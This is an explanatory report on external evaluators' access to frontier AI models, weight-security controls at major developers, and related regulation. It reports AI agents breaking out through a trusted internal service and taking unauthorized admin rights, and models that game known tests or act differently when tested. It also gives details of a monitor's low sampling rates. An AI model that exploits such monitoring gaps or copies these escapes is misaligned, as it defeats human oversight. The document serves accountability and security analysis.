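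Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later learned that the model had never been trained that way.

The interface they recommended would offer:

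- token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- fine-tuning, at least on examples of good answers
- versions that stay available after newer models appear, so that others can repeat an experiment
- families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size
- more information about how the developer trained each model.

Trusted researchers would get the more sensitive functions, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

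Bucknall and Trager left any way to inspect or change a model's internals out of their research interface because they considered such access too sensitive when the methods were so immature. One interviewee said no technique was then mature enough to be practical on the largest models, though interviewees agreed that mature methods would be especially valuable for evaluation. Researchers have since used remote tools to run such experiments on models with 70 billion weights, so a research interface designed today would have less reason to exclude this kind of access.

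### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for evaluators. One reason they give is that an evaluator who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. This matters especially if the weights are stolen, because the thief would have the model without the filter. A test without fine-tuning may also miss abilities that the thief could bring out by fine-tuning the model.

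Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests. It treats them as the necessary minimum for an audit because they examine the system as people will use it, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The first advantage disappears if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also thought sampling alone still allowed plenty of useful evaluation.

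The two positions are compatible because they concern different claims an evaluator might make. A single black-box demonstration can prove that a model can do something dangerous. To argue that it can't, an evaluator has to rule out abilities that the model hides or that a little training would bring out, and black-box access is poorly suited to this. Developers usually want to make this second kind of claim before a release. Yet according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders in January 2026 often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and deeper access was "highly limited".

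### The security case and RUSI's framework

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access. Every outside account gives attackers another way in, and the evaluator's own security may be weaker than the developer's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that remote testing often exposes credentials over the internet.

Withholding the weights file doesn't remove the risk of theft either. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations could approximately reconstruct its weights. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, so a ban on showing any weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. An output cap also limits theft through activations.

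The most systematic attempt to sort these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. Their matrix rates kinds of access against kinds of risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes an attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this, with a dash where they gave no rating:

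| Access to | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

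Even letting someone only ask a model questions carries some risk of theft, because a rival can train an imitation on the answers. Access that lets someone change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind overall.

The rows are too broad to settle the choice between direct and indirect access. "Internals, reading" covers both seeing a few activations and downloading every weight, and "Internals, changing" covers both fine-tuning through an interface and having full control of the weights. A cautious developer could cite the "high" ratings as a reason to refuse a training interface, even though it never releases the base model. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence accumulates.

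The labels also cause confusion. The matrix takes its three levels, AL1 to AL3, from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026). RUSI's version puts fine-tuning in AL2, the grey-box level, while Casper and colleagues had listed it only under white-box and de facto white-box access. An evaluation report that mentions "grey-box access" therefore needs to specify what the evaluators could do.

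RUSI's controls come mostly from ordinary computer security. Evaluators get only the access they need for the test (least privilege) and lose it when the test ends, preferably through credentials that expire automatically. They request, and the interface releases, only the information the test needs (data minimisation). Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging sessions, vetting evaluators and agreeing in the contract when evaluators must destroy their data. Automatic expiry is probably the most worthwhile of these controls, since it takes little effort and doesn't remove access from anyone who still needs it.

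One proposed contract term would prohibit evaluators from logging outputs in a way that would let them train an imitation of the model. This could cause trouble because evaluators have to keep outputs to support their findings, and 10,000 saved transcripts look the same whether they are kept as evidence or as training data. The contract would have to specify how long evaluators may keep outputs, where, and for what purpose.

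Hurel and colleagues don't want security to become an excuse for refusing evaluation. They reject blanket restrictions and recommend "limiting the attack surface without limiting the evaluation surface". But they decline to define how much access is sufficient, so a developer could adopt every control on their list and still give outsiders very little access.

### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

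Physical security can make up for some weaknesses of a remote interface. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) suggests that auditors work in secure reading rooms like those intelligence agencies use. Like staff in the isolated rooms, auditors would have full access to the model but couldn't bring in phones or take out drives. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks prompted the proposal.

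Their cheaper alternative is a laptop that has no USB port or printer connection and can only log in to the company's research system. Information then leaves no faster than it appears on the screen. In the earlier example, 500 billion weights at 4 bits each filled 167 million pages, which would take more than five years to photograph at one page a second. The laptop protects a short secret, such as a training recipe, much less well because it fits into one photograph, whereas a room without phones protects both the weights and the secret.

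Volkov and colleagues name two drawbacks, the expense of the room and the inconvenience of working there. They leave open whether the inconvenience would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. They also suggest placing rooms in universities, which would help academics but give the developer more sites to protect. Other fields have long used inspections on the owner's premises. Casper and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities.

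The risk from auditors may be smaller than developers fear. Charnock and colleagues propose vetting auditors and making them wait before working for a competitor. Many of the developer's own staff could join a competitor without such a wait.

On-site work can also expose evaluators' test questions, because the company can see them if it logs activity on the computers it provides. A model trained on those questions could pass the next time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. Casper and colleagues describe a method in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. This keeps the weights from the auditors, but the developer may still see the tests.

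Confidential computing could in principle protect both developers and outside evaluators. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model in protected hardware, with an interface that returns measurements instead of weights and a check on all data that leaves. The paper describes the hardware as ready for use, although chip makers still exclude physical attacks from their security claims. The interface still needs to be built and tested.

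### What evaluators could do in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried a different kind of deep access in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

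METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined the results with tests of models that companies had shared and unpublished information from those companies. The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. METR does not seem to have needed a copy of any company's weights for this work. From Anthropic, it mainly needed access to software, staff and documents.

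METR and Redwood Research had a harder task at OpenAI that summer, when they spent six days on site investigating the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put together the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. But they couldn't send prompts to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

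The investigators may have been unable to query that model because OpenAI locked down its weights in July. If so, a sensible precaution prevented the obvious experiment of putting the model back in a similar situation to see what it did. A locked-down model can still run in a sealed test environment, so the developer could reserve such an environment for investigators before an incident happens.

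Charnock and colleagues recommend making evaluators' visits continuous and giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer that refused a request would have to explain why. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. There may not be enough evaluators, because few organisations are qualified and each visit takes staff away from other tests.

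### Are outsiders falling behind?

Better access to a released model doesn't help an evaluator who needs to study an unreleased one. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in fits this view, since an unreleased research model carried out most of it.

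In *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 forum post, Cleo Nardo estimates that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Outsiders who use AI for safety research would then have weaker tools than the companies they are trying to check.

The size of this handicap depends on how fast AI improves. Nardo takes figures from a forecast in which the best internal models speed up software research 2.8-fold in June 2028, 84-fold in February 2029 and 1,700-fold in May 2029. Outsiders using models three months older would get speed-ups of 2, 9 and 84 on those dates, which would put them behind by factors of 1.4, 9 and 20. These numbers are very speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap, because outsiders do many kinds of work that AI speeds up less than software.

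Delays are one reason outside researchers may lack access. A company may also never release its best model, charge too much for it, or keep fine-tuning to itself. Nardo considered safeguards a minor obstacle, but several people who replied disagreed. One reported that restrictions on cybersecurity had seriously hindered research on controlling AI systems. Another said that Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's model Fable without the strict limits on AI research.

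Nardo puts the chance that the current generation of models is the last on general sale at only about 10%. Companies need revenue, which may prevent them from keeping their best models to themselves for long, although Nardo notes that they might keep growing as more customers adopt the current models, or find money from governments or other sources. Even if sales continue, the delay before release would remain, and customers rarely need to inspect a model's activations, so commercial pressure won't produce the access evaluators want.

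A reader who shares Nardo's concern gave a more persuasive reply. AI companies increasingly want systems that remain safe even if an attacker gains an employee's access. An interface that protects the weights from a company's own researchers can also serve outside researchers at little extra cost. The reader suggests that risk need not rise much if there are, for instance, a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access. Nevo's calculation supports this. Adding 20 outsiders to 100 employees, all 99.9% trustworthy, raises the chance of at least one leak only from about 10% to about 11%.

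This makes access easier to give, but a company may still refuse it. One participant in the discussion of *Model access for third parties* had expected security to be the main obstacle. They changed their mind when Anthropic gave early access to its model Mythos to organisations that run critical infrastructure, rather than to those with the best security. A safety group would not have been included even if its security were perfect.

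## How far do frontier developers limit access, and what are they required to do?

Developers decide how much access outsiders get, and they have nearly as much freedom over their own employees' access to weights. Most public information about this access comes from the companies. Anthropic publishes the most, so its documents are the best source on which protections are in use and which are still planned.

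### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on the weights of models under "ASL-3", its standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. (The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the scales are separate.) Five of the ten bear directly on who can take a copy:

- A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights.
- Network limits slow the transfer of data out of sensitive environments.
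- Cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.
- People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Only devices that the company manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights.

Anthropic reports that these measures are in place, but the public can't see the exceptions. In its February report, Anthropic redacted part of a note on the second-employee rule. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the next report by the security blog rud.is, Anthropic lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

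Anthropic also does not publish its output limit. A 250-gigabyte copy, like the 4-bit one in the earlier example, would take under six hours to transfer out at 100 megabits per second, 23 days at 1 megabit per second, and about 71 years at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour. Anthropic claims only that its limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect, which could be true at any of these speeds.

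Anthropic has published a plan for internal interfaces but no report of a result. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still carries a non-binding list from October 2024, which includes giving researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". The list also includes approval by several people, temporary permissions and fake weights as bait for intruders. The ten controls Anthropic listed in 2026 include approval by a second person and short sessions for privileged accounts, but not the researcher tooling. Anthropic may have built the tooling without mentioning it, since the 2026 list covers only "notable" controls. The last such tool it described in detail, Garcon in 2021, let users retrieve the weights on request.

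Anthropic doesn't say how many people can reach the weights either, but it does say that its ASL-3 protections aren't designed to stop some of them. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it changed a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The February report defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Any researcher who can request access therefore counts, whatever their skill. The second-employee rule is aimed at these people, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them.

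The exclusion may also cover people who don't work for Anthropic. The company's main commercial models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, and some administrators at those three companies presumably have persistent access to systems that process the weights.

The report lists internal models that generate preference scores for reinforcement learning (reward models) and small models that detect misuse, but the appendix on weight security mentions neither. A reward model built from an ASL-3 model might get the same protection as the original, but Anthropic doesn't say so, and it doesn't mention storing the two separately.

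The more serious classifier failure so far came from a setting rather than from theft. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, about 50,000 people working for data vendors exchanged some 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the classifiers that block biological misuse were off. The setting that switched them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Storing the classifiers' weights more securely would not have prevented the failure. A mistake in the surrounding code or settings can also defeat a reward model, as OpenAI's sign error showed in 2019.

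A second incident on the same platforms reflects better on indirect access. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, for about two weeks. But they took no weights, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, so Anthropic could end their access, and did so within 90 minutes of learning about it.

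Controls on AI agents depend partly on monitoring, and there the August report gives unusually precise numbers. One of Anthropic's monitors samples 25% of the impactful actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If each action has an independent chance of being in the sample, the monitor will almost certainly see at least one of a coding agent's first 20 actions. For an agent in the second group, the chance of catching even one action in 100 is

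1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

All the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

Anthropic's promises for the future are weaker than its recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends that not even the chief executive be able to get around the internal rules on using them. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, log all critical AI development activity and fund ambitious security research. It says it can't commit to the stricter measures on its own, because a cautious company that stopped to build defences might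 lose ground to careless ones.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, two of these research projects had begun by April 2026. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's most specific public account of its weight protection is a June 2024 blog post on securing its research infrastructure. The post described requiring several people to approve access to the storage that held research weights, and allowing outgoing network connections only to listed destinations. It gave no limit on volume and no number of people. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to stronger security for models it rates "High" in capability, with examples such as least privilege and several layers of defence. These are general enough that a developer could satisfy them in many ways.

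Later information comes from press reports and incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough staff vetting. These changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model.

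The July 2026 break-in showed that a list of allowed destinations can fail, since the agents got out through a trusted internal service. When OpenAI then locked down the research model, it removed copies from their original research locations, so ordinary research storage had apparently held them until then. OpenAI hasn't described any interface that prevents its researchers from accessing the weights, or said how it stores the alignment reward models it now uses in training.

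Google DeepMind mostly publishes goals. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, such as SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, the company presents these as recommendations that work only if other developers follow them. The first version, from 2024, was more concrete about access. One of its levels would have involved changing internal tools so that nobody outside the core research team could access raw weights on their own. Later versions refer to RAND's scale instead. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind have also proposed using interfaces and giving fewer people access, but the company hasn't reported how far it has carried out these proposals.

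xAI, the maker of Grok, publishes least. Its 2025 risk framework claims security sufficient to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its models, and doesn't explain how.

| Developer | People who can reach weights | Approval by a second person | Output limit | Interfaces for researchers | Reward models and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No number | In place, with undisclosed caveats | In place, no figure | Planned in 2024, no result reported | Listed, no separate protection described |
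| OpenAI | No number | In place for research weights in 2024 | Allowed destinations only, no figure | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed about storage |
| Google DeepMind | No number | A goal in 2024 | Nothing disclosed | Proposed in research | Nothing disclosed |
| xAI | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed |

An empty cell doesn't prove that a company lacks the control. Google has defended its networks against state attackers for far longer than the other three companies have existed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details that would help an attacker. But if a company can safely disclose that a second employee approves access, it could also disclose whether it stores reward models separately.

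### The December 2026 security ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 (summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe*, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*).

One named source, Brianna Rosen, went further and said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security practices. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Rosen thinks stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She acknowledged that these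 changes could slow the companies' work.

OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic agreed that defending against states needed more investment, and said this was a matter for government as well as industry. It may also have disputed the ratings. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, but other accounts of the article don't mention this. If his account is accurate, the objection is fair, because an outside assessor can't see an approval log or test an output limit.

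For Anthropic, though, the rating is believable even without the unnamed sources. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with significant access. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. So on paper, ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does. The August risk report conceded that Anthropic doesn't meet the bar for sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers, and said no other frontier developer does either.

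OpenAI has published no comparable statement of whom it excludes from access. The best public evidence is again the July 2026 break-in, when agents gained unauthorized administrator rights over a research cluster, which in effect made them insiders. They aren't known to have taken any weights.

"At or just below" is imprecise. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the assessors used RAND's 2024 benchmark or its 2026 list of 262 controls. A company that met 250 of those controls could reasonably count as just below SL3, but it would matter a great deal whether the missing 12 concerned paperwork or researchers' access to the weights.

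The gap could also widen, for several reasons Anthropic gives in the August report, as summarised by rud.is. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers gain from better models faster than defenders can improve their systems. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies defend against other misuse by checking customers more carefully and making models harder to imitate from their answers.

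### What the rules require

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Europe currently has the most detailed requirements.

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed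 only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The chapter's security measures come close to RAND's SL3. Signatories should keep a register of every place that stores weights, authorise only the people and software that need access, and review those authorisations at least every six months. They should have a security team or automated tools check any software interface that can reach the weights, and harden those interfaces against theft, for example by limiting the rate of output. They should also limit how many people can reach weights through interfaces that are not hardened. The Code sets no maximum, so a company could go from 800 people to 700 and say that it had limited access. RAND would allow 100 people under an output cap and 50 in an isolated room.

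Signatories may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They also choose their own security goal, as long as it covers outside attackers without state backing, insiders and any other attackers they expect. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may fall short of this requirement. The Code doesn't specify how capable an insider the defences must stop, so the exclusion isn't necessarily a breach, but the Commission would have good reason to ask about it.

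The Code doesn't mention reward models. Its measures protect the unreleased parameters of general-purpose models, and a reward model, which outputs a single score, is arguably not general-purpose. A developer could follow every measure and still keep its reward models on an ordinary research server. Signatories should also check training data for signs of tampering, which helps indirectly because that data could include the human comparisons a reward model learns from.

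American rules require companies to describe their security but let them choose how strong it is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. Anthropic's framework has a section on protecting weights. A developer that breaks its published commitments faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to keep those commitments vague.

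According to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, the bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. But the theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might never have to report that a state had quietly copied a model and kept it for its own use. Under the European Code, signatories should report serious security breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

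New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California's SB 53 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law contains a rule about reward models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer and vaguer. According to Reuters (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is voluntary, so compliance will depend on how much the companies value the government's goodwill. Until the standards appear, it is unclear whether they will include limits on access to weights, let alone rules for graders.

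| Rule | Binding? | Who has to follow it | What it asks about weights | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Companies that signed | Hardened interfaces, limited number of people, output limits as one method | Not mentioned |
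| California SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers | A published description of how they secure weights | Not mentioned |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies | Not yet known | Not yet known |

### How could an outsider check?

Published frameworks and the Accord's auditors are of little use unless someone can test a claim such as "a second employee approves access". RAND's 2026 version of SL3 makes such claims easier to test than its 2024 report did, because it follows the NIST catalogue of controls. NIST also publishes a guide that assessors can use to check each control by examining the records, interviewing the people responsible and testing the mechanism. These checks are fairly simple to apply to weights.

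To test an output limit, the auditor puts a file of random numbers, the same size as a 4-bit copy of the weights, on the machines that store them and tries to send it out by every available route. The file is worthless, so nothing is lost if it gets out. If it arrives within an afternoon, the limit would do little to slow a theft.

To check the number of people with access, the auditor needs the permission lists of every system that stores weights or their encryption keys, including emergency accounts and AI agents. The company's own count of "researchers with access" would miss many of the entries on those lists.

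For second-person approval, the auditor can compare the log of approvals with a separate log of who opened the files. Checking every entry may be impossible at a large company, but a random sample works surprisingly well. If 1% of accesses lacked approval, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Finding no unapproved access would be good evidence that it is rare, but not that it never happens, and a single theft is enough to do harm. The check also depends on both logs being complete. An Anthropic employee once ran agents on a sensitive cluster outside its monitoring, and the company found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

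Separate storage of reward models is just as testable. The auditor uses an ordinary training engineer's account to try to read the reward model's file, load an unapproved version and replace the scores on their way to the training machines. The auditor then tries to connect to the reward model's store from the sandbox where the policy model works. All four attempts should fail. No rule described above requires such a test, but a developer could commission one within weeks.

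An auditor can run these tests without being given the weights, but needs to work inside the company with accounts and logs, so ratings made from outside can only be rough. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, except for limited redactions such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR assesses risk more broadly than a security audit would, but an auditor with the same access could run most of these tests.

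If companies object that an auditor's findings would help attackers, the auditor could publish which controls passed and give the details only to the developer and a regulator. Anthropic already gives every full-time employee the full version of the security roadmap that it redacts for the public, so a few vetted auditors would add very little risk by comparison.
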